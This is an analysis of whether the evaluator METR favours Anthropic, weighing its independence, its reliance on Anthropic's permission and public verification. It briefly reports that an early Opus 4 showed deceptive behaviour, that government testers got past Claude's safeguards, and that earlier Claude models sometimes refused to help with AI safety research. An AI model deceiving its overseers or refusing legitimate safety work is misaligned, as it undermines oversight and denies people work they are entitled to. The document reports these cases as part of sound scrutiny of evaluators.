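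METR has done roughly similar work on Anthropic and OpenAI in three areas: tests before release, attacks on monitoring systems, and investigations of incidents. That is too few to show whether it goes easy on Anthropic. If METR had no preference and was equally likely in each area to come out harder on either company, all three would still favour Anthropic one time in eight by luck. It would take five comparisons, all favouring Anthropic, to bring that chance below one in twenty. The companies' models may also differ in safety. If Anthropic's were safer, a fair tester would be kinder to them, and if they were more dangerous, treating both companies equally would favour Anthropic.

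Anthropic has also asked for more of this scrutiny than its competitors. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, while the nearest equivalent for OpenAI on METR's list is a review of the tests for its openly released gpt-oss model. The extra reviews add to both the published criticism of Anthropic and the published agreement with it, so simply counting harsh or friendly documents would be misleading.

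### Government testers and other evaluators

If METR were hiding problems with Claude, other testers should have found things that METR missed or played down. Apollo Research, which also tests models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it, according to Anthropic's technical document for the model. METR got permission to discuss the observations with Apollo. It also asked Anthropic for evidence about the deceptive behaviour in early versions and how the company had dealt with it, and received some.

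Government testers have also criticised Claude. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute reported that it got round the model's safeguards in most of its attempts. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee whose appointment had worried some of the American institute's staff, then headed AI safety there. The result is hard to reconcile with the fear that he would protect his old associates, although the institute added that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. In the report that METR reviewed in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

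These testers are a useful but not fully independent check on METR. The British institute supports METR, which describes it as a partner. Accenture has no such history with the donors, but unlike METR, it takes a fee from Anthropic for its work. An evaluator with no ties to the movement, the company or the company's money would be valuable mainly because such ties could not easily explain any agreement with METR.

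### Bias, permission and verification

Critics often treat three separate problems as one. METR might be biased towards Anthropic, it might depend on Anthropic's permission, or its readers might be unable to check its work. Solving one would not solve the others.

The published record contains little sign of bias. METR publicly said that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, and it published a higher estimate of acceleration than the company had. But people who think alike may overlook the same dangers, and counting METR's criticisms would not reveal that. More access would not solve this problem, and might make it worse if METR's staff spent more time with Anthropic's. Giving the same evidence to a second team with a different background would be a better test.

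Needing Anthropic's permission would limit even an impartial METR. In November, METR could not interview people about the excluded topics or use the information that Anthropic withheld, and in the spring it published only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto. More independent funding or stricter hiring at METR would not change this. The October terms help because they end Anthropic's control over whether METR publishes, but Anthropic still controls what METR may examine.

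Verification got worse in 2026 even as METR's access improved. On 4 December Anthropic wrote to a UK parliamentary committee, declining to give it the full text of the November assessment. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap explains why Anthropic would not publish the text where competitors could read it, but it is a weaker reason to refuse legislators if they were willing to read it in confidence. In the United States, Mowshowitz had already urged Congress to subpoena the full report, a suggestion he credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

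Anthropic does have some reason to worry about how many people hold its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A parliamentary committee would probably be an easier target than METR. Britain's AI Security Institute could read the full report with less risk and tell Parliament whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, though critics could fairly point out that the institute helps fund METR.
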